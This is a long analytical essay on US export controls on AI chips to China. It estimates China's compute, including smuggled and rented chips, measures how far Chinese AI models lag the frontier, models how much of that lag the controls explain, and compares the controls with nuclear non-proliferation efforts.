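The computing power that Chinese firms rent is harder to count. From October 2023, American rules barred firms from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rules didn't expressly cover a data centre that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became large importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that firms could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. That is the most that customers worldwide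 could rent, and Chinese firms rent only part of it.

New rules closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. They require a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies thought the rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times the annual rate of the Hopper sales to China. The forecast also covers new licence requirements for five other countries, so not all of that revenue comes from Chinese renting, but it suggests that renting had become a bigger source of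 computing power for China than legal imports.

### China's total, with and without controls

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents.

| China's compute around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
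|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.1 million | 5% |
| With smuggled chips (median) | About 1.8 million | 8% |
| With capacity rented from Western cloud firms | About 2.7 million | 12% |

The last row, ChinaTalk's estimate, uses its own counts of the other sources, so the difference between the rows is only a rough guide to the amount rented. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and arrived at 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk says this method involved a lot of guessing.

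If China's share of computing power without the controls had matched its 15 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, it would have had about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. Those sales were of deliberately weakened chips, so Chinese firms might have bought more if unrestricted ones had been available. A 20 per cent share would have given them 4.4 million. The actual 2.7 million is 82 per cent of the lower estimate and 61 per cent of the higher one.

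The effect in 2026 looks much larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 13 million of the 22 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, and 2026 would add about 33 million, 15 per cent of which is 5 million. Huawei's 750,000 new chips each have less computing power than an H100, and few legal imports reached the mainland. Allowing for smuggled and rented chips, the controls probably kept 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents from China during the year. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from rented chips.

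### From a 21- to 49-fold advantage down to 1.2-fold

The Institute for Progress estimated that chips produced in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China. People often quote this as the ratio of the two countries' total AI compute. The estimate assumes that the United States exports no chips to China, that none are smuggled in, and that governments maintain and strengthen equipment controls. It doesn't count compute that China rents.

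The estimate ranges from 21-fold to 49-fold depending on how precisely the chips do arithmetic. A chip that stores each number in 4 bits instead of 8 can calculate faster but makes more rounding errors. Nvidia's B300, the best Blackwell chip, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The 21-fold figure uses 8-bit speeds, and the 49-fold figure assumes that American firms learn to use 4-bit arithmetic fully while Chinese firms can't use it on their own chips. The 49-fold figure is probably too high, because most AI training didn't use 4 bits when the institute published it in December 2025, and Huawei's 950PR now supports 4-bit arithmetic.

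The institute then ran nine scenarios with H200 exports. It assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on weakened Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and would still smuggle some full-strength Blackwells. It also assumed that imports would add to Huawei's production without replacing any of it. With no limit on sales, the American advantage fell to 1.3- to 4.0-fold at 8-bit precision, or 2.1- to 6.7-fold at 4-bit precision. The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2-fold.

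That lowest figure requires an enormous volume of sales. Suppose every chip sold to China is one that American buyers would otherwise have had, and let $x$ be the share they give up. Starting from a 21-fold advantage, a ratio of 1.2 requires

$$\frac{1-x}{1/21+x} = 1.2, \qquad x \approx 0.43$$

so China would have to buy about 43 per cent of the year's American supply. The January rule would never have allowed this. Its limit of 890,000 chips would have multiplied China's new compute by about 3.5, and cut the advantage to between 6- and 14-fold if the two think tanks used similar baselines. In the event, Chinese firms received far fewer.

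### Other estimates of the ratio

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares only Huawei and Nvidia. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Nvidia would therefore produce 25 times Huawei's computing power in 2026, which is near the lower end of the Institute for Progress's range. This agreement is less meaningful than it appears, because the council assumed far more chips than Huawei seems to have made.

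Epoch AI starts from memory and gets a much wider gap. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives

$$73 \times 3 \approx 220 \quad \text{in 2026}, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100 \quad \text{in 2028}$$

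The 2028 figure includes only memory made in Chinese factories. The 2026 figure probably does too, in which case it leaves out the grey-market memory that Huawei is using now.

Within the range of about 20 to 220, the lower figures are probably closer to the truth for 2026, because Huawei has made more chips than Chinese memory alone would allow. The ratio is even lower for compute in use. With smuggled chips included, the rest of the world had about 11 times as much as China at the end of 2025, and rented capacity narrows the gap further.

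### Would selling chips erase the lead or hold back Huawei?

Opponents of selling H200s to China say the sales would give away the American advantage. According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would advance China's computing capacity by at least two to three years. Although the H200 is an older chip, the Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese labs could use it to build training clusters as powerful as the best American ones at about 50 per cent higher cost.

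Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. He called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The worry is that Huawei can spend its revenue on better chips, and that Chinese programmers who have to use its Ascend chips will fix the chips' software. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

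The opponents have the better case for now. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so an imported H200 would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace a Huawei chip. The Chinese government also protects Huawei's market. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so American permission did little to take customers from Huawei. The software argument has the same weakness, because the Chinese government had already made the AI company DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia ones.

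The argument for selling American chips to China would be stronger if Chinese memory production grew enough for Huawei to meet demand, which is unlikely before 2028. An American chip would then be more likely to replace a Chinese one, and Huawei would lose revenue it could have spent on its next design. But Beijing would also have even less reason to let the American chips in.

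## How far behind is Chinese frontier AI, and how much of the lag do the controls explain?

In most tests published during 2026, the best Chinese AI models performed like American models released four to eight months earlier. Chip controls probably explained one to five months of that lag at the start of the year, and their effect was growing. The one-to-five-month estimate is much weaker than the measurements of the lag, because it relies on a simple formula and a guess about how many chips China would have had without the controls.

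### The measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It measures the lag on each day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within a point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

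Such figures depend on how one defines the lag, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the scores rarely match. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so the lag was eight months counting from GPT-5 and five from Gemini. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On the day Kimi was released, the best American model led it by 6.1 points, or about five months of progress at that rate. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation gave a lag of nearly seven months.

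Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average. Most leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison groups models by openness rather than by country, so it would include an open American model and exclude a closed Chinese one, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Four months may understate the gap, since the average difference was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

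The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release, did worse on hacking and software tasks than Anthropic's Opus 4, which had come out more than five months before it. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task is

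$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

V4 Pro's ability was close to GPT-5's. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an estimate of the lag only for hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse in that attack than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never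 been at the frontier, so its lag on this test was probably more than 7 months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version of GLM, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking.

| Tester | Date | Chinese models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best at each date | General ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
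| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6–7 months |

### Why public benchmarks may understate the lag

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. It reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also gained full control of the target in none of 41 tests, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The two agencies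 didn't convert these results into a lag in months.

Developers can choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, rather than eight. It scored 90 per cent on GPQA, a public set of science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91. The difference was much larger on tests whose questions aren't public. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, they scored 46 and 63 per cent.

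A model may have seen public test questions in its training data, and its developers may have tuned it to do well on similar tests. Old tests are also too easy to show much difference between the best models, because if one scores 90 per cent, another can beat it by at most 10 points. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If that holds for Chinese models, a four-month lag on public tests would be nearly eight months on private ones.

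Private tests can err in the other direction, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own rented chips, and it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects the agency of having a political agenda, and points out that the gap in an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis had stayed roughly constant while CAISI's had widened. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its next report gave a shorter lag.

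Most of these comparisons also cover only publicly available models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, China's real lag is longer than the measured one.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A simple formula shows how long a lag one might expect from a given shortage of chips. Suppose the leader's effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grows $g$-fold a year, and a rival always has $1/R$ as much. The rival's effective compute at time $t$ equals what the leader had $L$ years earlier, so

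$$\frac{g^{t}}{R} = g^{\,t-L}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is $\ln 10/\ln 5 \approx 1.4$ years behind if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and 0.85 years behind if it grows fifteenfold. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader had a tenth of its present compute more recently.

A common estimate is that the compute used to train the largest models grows about five-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about three-fold, so $g$ is around 15. Using $g = 5$ either leaves out the efficiency gains or describes a period of much slower growth. Epoch AI's training figures provide a rough check. GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps $5 \times 10^{26}$ in July 2025, so compute grew almost four-fold a year. DeepSeek's R1 outscored GPT-4 after 22 months with a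 fifth of the compute, so efficiency must have grown at least 2.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives more than 9, and the true figure should be higher because R1 was a much better model than GPT-4.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's ($R$) | Where the ratio comes from | Lag at $g = 5$ | Lag at $g = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | New American and Chinese compute in 2026 with unlimited H200 sales | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
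| 4 | China with 20% of world compute | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5.7 | China with 15% of world compute | 13 months | 8 months |
| 7.3 | China with 12%, its estimated share around the end of 2025 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 | Illustration | 17 months | 10 months |
| 21 | New compute in 2026 with no exports, 8-bit arithmetic | 23 months | 13 months |
| 49 | New compute in 2026 with no exports, 4-bit arithmetic | 29 months | 17 months |

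The formula's most important assumption is that the rival gets every new algorithm immediately. If its methods were a year behind and efficiency tripled each year, the rival would lose another factor of three in effective compute, which would add $\ln 3/\ln 15 \approx 0.4$ years, or about five months, to the lag. The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant, that both sides use the same share of their compute to develop models, and that a model's ability depends only on effective compute.

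### Why the lag isn't longer

The Institute for Progress's ratios of 21 and 49 imply a lag of more than a year, even at the faster growth rate. The measured lag is shorter partly because those ratios describe chips made in 2026, whereas companies trained most of that year's models on chips they already had. Chinese companies' existing chips included Nvidia chips they had bought legally before the rules tightened. Around the end of 2025, the rest of the world had about seven times as much compute as Chinese firms owned, smuggled or rented in total. That ratio implies a lag of nine months at $g = 15$, which is already close to what CAISI measured.

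New controls take time to affect models because a company has to install chips and train on them before it can release a model. If it can't buy chips today, the effect might appear a year later. The wide gap in new chips in 2026 should therefore show up mainly in the models of 2027.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into one model. Suppose American firms have 21 units of compute and use a third of it to develop models, while Chinese firms have 1 unit and use two-thirds of it. The ratio of development compute is then 7 to 0.67, or 10.5, and the expected lag at $g = 15$ falls from 13 months to 10. American firms may well use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, but the shares aren't public.

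Even so, some Chinese companies do better than their own compute would suggest. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The formula would put Zhipu at least ten months behind, but its GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind in CAISI's tests.

Efficient methods explain part of this. In early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 scored only 2.2 points lower on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 3, which had used about 100 times as much training compute. xAI may have used its chips unusually badly, which would exaggerate DeepSeek's efficiency, but the comparison still shows that performance follows the size of a training run only loosely. Most Chinese developers also publish their models, so they can build on one another's work. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional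 commission, credits this openness with keeping them close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

Another explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower gets some of the benefit of the other developer's experiments while using much less compute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, and outsiders can't easily measure how much it helps. Distillation could explain why Chinese models follow the frontier closely without passing it, because a company can't distill a model it can't yet access.

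### What DeepSeek's chips show

DeepSeek used American chips to train V3, which became the best-known argument against the controls when the company built R1 on it in January 2025. V3's technical report of December 2024 describes a final training run of just under two months on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first American limits. An H800 calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level software to work around this. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 rules had a large gap and that clever engineering could make up for one weakness in a chip, but not that Chinese companies could do without Nvidia.

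DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because they trained models and used data less efficiently. By the formula, a factor of four corresponds to a six-month lag at $g = 15$. If Liang was right, this inefficiency alone could have explained about half a year of lag in 2024, apart from any difference in the number of chips.

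DeepSeek later improved its methods a great deal but hardly increased its training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3.2, released in December 2025, used less than 25 per cent more training compute than the original V3 a year earlier, while the compute used in the largest American training runs had been growing several-fold a year. In V3.2's technical report, DeepSeek says the model had less world knowledge than its leading closed rivals because it was trained with less compute. That explanation is consistent with Epoch's estimates, though a company that is behind has a reason to blame its chips.

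The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, so the delay came from Chinese policy as well as US export controls.

### The share that the controls explain

If the controls set China back, the lag should have grown after the broad rules of October 2022, but Epoch AI's index starts only in January 2023. There is little evidence from before then. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α, which was slightly larger but not necessarily as good, 11 months later. In August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which its developers said did better than GPT-3 on several English tests. So China was probably one to two years behind before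 the rules took effect.

The lag therefore seems to have shrunk since the controls began, and they can't be its original cause. Even the 14-month gap after GPT-4 mostly reflects an earlier American lead, because OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022, before the controls began. The controls may still have had an effect, because China's AI companies became much richer and more skilled after 2022 and might have closed more of the gap with more chips.

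The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls added to the lag. China's earlier share of Nvidia's sales suggests that without them it would have held 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At $g = 15$, that share gives an expected lag of 7.7 months. Its actual share of about 12 per cent gives 8.8 months, so the controls added about one month. If China would otherwise have had 20 per cent, they added nearly three. At $g = 5$, they added two months if China would have had 15 per cent, and four and a half if it would have had 20. By these estimates, the controls explained less than half of the lag in early 2026, and perhaps as little as an eighth.

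The effect of the 2026 shortage should be larger. If the controls kept another 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents from China during the year, the rest of the world would end 2026 with about 9 to 14 times China's compute, instead of 5.7 times. That difference equals two to four months of lag at $g = 15$, or three to seven at $g = 5$.

These estimates could be too low. They treat every H100-equivalent as equally useful, although Huawei's software fails more often and smuggled chips are hard to assemble into one large cluster. They also leave out the effect of scarce compute on research. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese researchers are less free to try new ideas because they lack chips, and that this makes it harder for China to attract Chinese scientists working in the United States. If so, part of China's disadvantage in algorithms and talent also comes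 from the controls.

However, much of that disadvantage has other causes. Qian writes that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. China's suppliers of specialised training data are also at an early stage. The estimates might also be too high because of distillation. If a Chinese company spends six months copying each American advance, extra chips might shorten that work a little, but the company would still have to wait for the advance.

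### Will the effect grow or fade?

The controls will have a larger effect if China's compute keeps growing more slowly than everyone else's. Each doubling of the ratio adds $\ln 2/\ln 15 \approx 0.26$ years, or about three months, to the lag. Compute may also matter more as training methods change. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from general text, would rise from 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. If most of the gains come from post-training, a follower can't catch up just by copying the leader's initial training run. American companies also say that their models now speed up their own research, which may favour whoever has the most chips to run them on. The Decoder notes that Chinese developers say the same.

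There were signs of a larger effect by late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after Washington began restricting the rental of foreign data centres. American companies had also made their models harder to distil. According to the article, the lag could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. The best Chinese model it cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and the nine-month figure combines the effects of chip controls with the separate effects of better defences against distillation.

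Other evidence from the same autumn suggests that the effect was fading. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Bloomberg's analyst thinks Chinese companies have learned to get more out of the hardware they have. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used R1 for anything of economic value.

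The 3 per cent figure is poor evidence about the lag. It compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a public test on which several models have similar scores, and a difference in scores can't be converted into months. The practical usefulness of the newer models is a better argument, because a lag at the frontier doesn't matter to a customer who needs only a certain level of ability once the Chinese model reaches it.

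The effect will probably grow through 2027, because the shortage of 2026 had barely reached released models by the end of that year. After that, much depends on Chinese memory production. If it expanded enough to halve the compute ratio, the expected lag would shrink by only about three months at $g = 15$. If American progress slowed, the lag would grow even though China had no fewer chips. A compute ratio of 10 means a lag of ten months at $g = 15$ but seventeen months at $g = 5$.

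## Where does the comparison with nuclear controls hold, and where does it fail?

Denying parts to a centrifuge programme may have delayed it by zero to three years, while the chip controls probably accounted for one to five months of China's AI lag at the start of 2026. The nuclear controls look more effective by length of delay alone, but a month's lag in AI is not worth the same as a month's delay in getting a bomb, and the two sets of controls cover different goods and aim at different targets.

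### Are chips like enriched uranium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang liken AI chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in the core of a bomb. On this view, governments should track advanced chips and keep them from dangerous actors, as they try to do with fissile material.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and they think AI has no input that suppliers can withhold so completely. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them into China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Chip controls can therefore provide only "a window of time" before competitors catch up.

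Horowitz and Kahn are right about the window, but they make nuclear materials sound easier to control than they were when they describe nuclear technology as dependent on scarce and geographically concentrated raw materials. Groves couldn't corner the world's uranium ore. The scarce material is enriched uranium, which a state can make for itself, as Kemp's fourteen countries showed. But only ASML has ever built a commercial EUV machine, so chips are easier to control than bomb material at the level of production equipment.

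Finished chips are harder to control, because companies sell them by the million to ordinary businesses. But smuggled chips lose their value quickly, whereas a bomb's worth of stolen uranium would still make a bomb a year later. If the compute in the largest training runs grows five-fold a year, smuggled chips that could fill a tenth of a leading cluster this year could fill only a fiftieth of one next year. A smuggler therefore has to keep delivering chips in growing numbers, which gives the authorities many chances to catch him.

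The comparison with fissile material fails completely for trained models, because anyone can copy a model's files almost for free. Chinese and American developers already give some models away. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if such models are good enough for most business and military uses, states will have much less reason to collect restricted chips.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that stopping progress in chipmaking would be easier than stopping nuclear proliferation, because a new nuclear state only has to reproduce a bomb from the 1940s, while a frontier chipmaker has to improve on the best product in the world using hundreds of specialised processes. Critics replied that the politics would be harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs, so those states gained from enforcing it, but every country would lose if chips stopped improving. This objection applies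 less to the present controls, since the United States and its allies keep making better chips and withhold them from China, an arrangement closer to the treaty's.

### One lithography firm, many parts suppliers

The biggest advantage that chip controls have over nuclear ones is that a single government can block a key machine. The Dutch government can keep EUV machines out of China by refusing a licence, and a machine the size of a school bus is hard to smuggle. Pakistan, by contrast, could look for another workshop when France stopped most of its order for bellows. So many European firms made something useful that American diplomats had to send about 300 requests in three years.

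*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out that AI chips can usually fit in a shoebox. Centrifuge parts are also small, and smugglers can use the same methods for both: front companies, false paperwork and shipment through third countries.

Relying on a single supplier also lets a single government end the control. Pakistan would have gained only one more source if another country had agreed to sell it inverters, whereas China could buy everything it needs for lithography if the Dutch changed their minds. Dutch support has limits. According to the study, the Dutch government declined to get involved when Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines.

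### A target that can hit back

Most of the states that started nuclear weapons projects after 1970 had little industry of their own, whereas China has a great deal, and its firms are good at improving on foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives the example of solar cells, where Chinese firms learned from Australian researchers, raised money from Californian investors and now account for 80 per cent of world exports. The faster a country's technical ability grows, the less supply controls can delay it, so this difference is a strong reason to expect a shorter delay from the chip controls.

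China can also recruit people who know how the machines work. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Soviet Union had very little access to American computer engineers, apart from rare cases such as Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, while China has hired specialists from ASML and TSMC.

China can also retaliate against American controls. It supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals in response. The threat of retaliation seems to deter Washington. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the Trump administration has held back from harsher action against chip smuggling in South-East Asia, and its main difficulty is restraining China without losing access to rare earths. Pakistan also had leverage over Washington, but only after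 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

China's needs are much larger, though. Pakistan had to acquire a few thousand centrifuges, and then it could make bomb material for years. To keep up in AI, China needs millions of chips a year, and each year's chips have to be better than the last. A leak that would have been enough for Pakistan would meet only a small part of China's needs.

### Catching up with something that moves

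Kemp argues that nuclear controls lost their force because a basic centrifuge stayed the same while countries became more capable. The best AI chips don't stay the same. Suppose a country's own ability falls short of what it needs by $D$ and grows by $g$ a year. If the requirement is fixed, the country gets there after $D/g$ years. If the requirement rises by $r$ a year, the time becomes

$$\frac{D}{g-r}$$

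and the country never gets there if $r$ is as large as $g$. With a shortfall of 10 and growth of 2 a year, a country catches up with a fixed technology in 5 years. It needs 10 years if the frontier advances by 1 a year.

The rapid pace of change in chip technology helps anyone who wants to keep China behind the frontier. The historian Chris Miller, cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argues that copying kept the Soviet Union behind too, because the technology had moved on by the time its engineers had fully reproduced a Western factory.

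Better algorithms make it harder to keep a particular ability, such as skill at hacking, from China, because a given ability needs fewer chips every year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train this year takes 10,000 next year and about 3,300 the year after. In the formula, the requirement falls by $e$ a year, so the country reaches it after $D/(g+e)$ years. With $e = 1$ and the same shortfall as before, that is 3.3 years, sooner than for the fixed technology.

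Rules that set a fixed limit also go out of date. Lewis recalls in *H200* that in the 1990s the United States controlled computers above a certain speed. Chips improved so fast that officials had to keep raising the limit, and buyers could link several permitted chips together to get around it. The US government hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind but, Lewis says, never managed it. He expects the current controls to fail in the same way, after making Chinese products more expensive and somewhat less capable.

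His other examples are American satellites, encryption software and drones, which foreign firms learned to replace. These are a good warning about controlling goods that several countries can make, but they are less relevant to EUV, which China has been trying to replace since about 2019 without yet producing a chip.

### Hidden plants and public models

Centrifuge plants are easy to hide, so governments often had to guess how far a nuclear programme had got. They can usually measure progress in chips and AI, because engineers have cut open each new Huawei processor and anyone can test a Chinese model within days of its release.

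This helps governments adjust the controls. In a 2026 essay that draws on a longer study of denial in several industries, the Takshashila Institution recommends regular assessments of the target's progress so that the supplier states can tighten or relax their rules. Officials today can find out which process node SMIC has reached once the phone goes on sale, whereas ACDA could only have guessed in 1981 whether Pakistan's engineers had learned to make bellows.

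Much of what matters is still unknown, including how many chips have been smuggled. The designers of a proposed AI chip registry, quoted by Galeev and Sastry, complained that the American export control bureau doesn't know where exported chips are. Nuclear inspectors at least keep accounts of declared uranium and plutonium.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, if American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to the measured lead to correct for this, though that figure is the author's own estimate.

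### What a year is worth

A state that gets its first bomb two years late has the same bomb it would have had earlier. Even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. So the value of the delay lies entirely in what happens before the bomb arrives. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a new government, a treaty or a war ends the programme. A two-year delay then gives

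$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.10$$

or a 10 per cent chance that the bomb never comes. Otherwise the benefit stops on the day of the first test.

AI development has no comparable finishing date. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every $d$ months. If a country lags by $m$ months, the longest tasks its models can complete are then shorter than the leader's by a factor of $2^{m/d}$.

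| Lag | Where it comes from | Factor if doubling takes 4 months | Factor if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Low estimate of the controls' effect, early 2026 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 months | High estimate of the controls' effect, early 2026 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag, 2023–2025 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | Illustration | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | Illustration | 64 | 11 |

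A one-year lag is therefore an eight-fold difference at the faster rate. Unlike a nuclear delay, this gap doesn't end when the follower reaches a milestone. The follower has weaker models for as long as the lag stays at a year. But the controls themselves account for only a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

These factors also overstate the practical difference. If a bank's tasks all take an hour, a model that can do a day's work unaided isn't eight times as useful to it as one that can do an hour's. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. *Hard Then, Harder Now* makes a similar point about the Soviet Union, which was behind in technology from the 1970s but remained dangerous.

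The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for some AI abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and predicts that China will have an equivalent within months. A delay of a few months gives defenders that much time to repair the software such a model could attack, but has little benefit after that.

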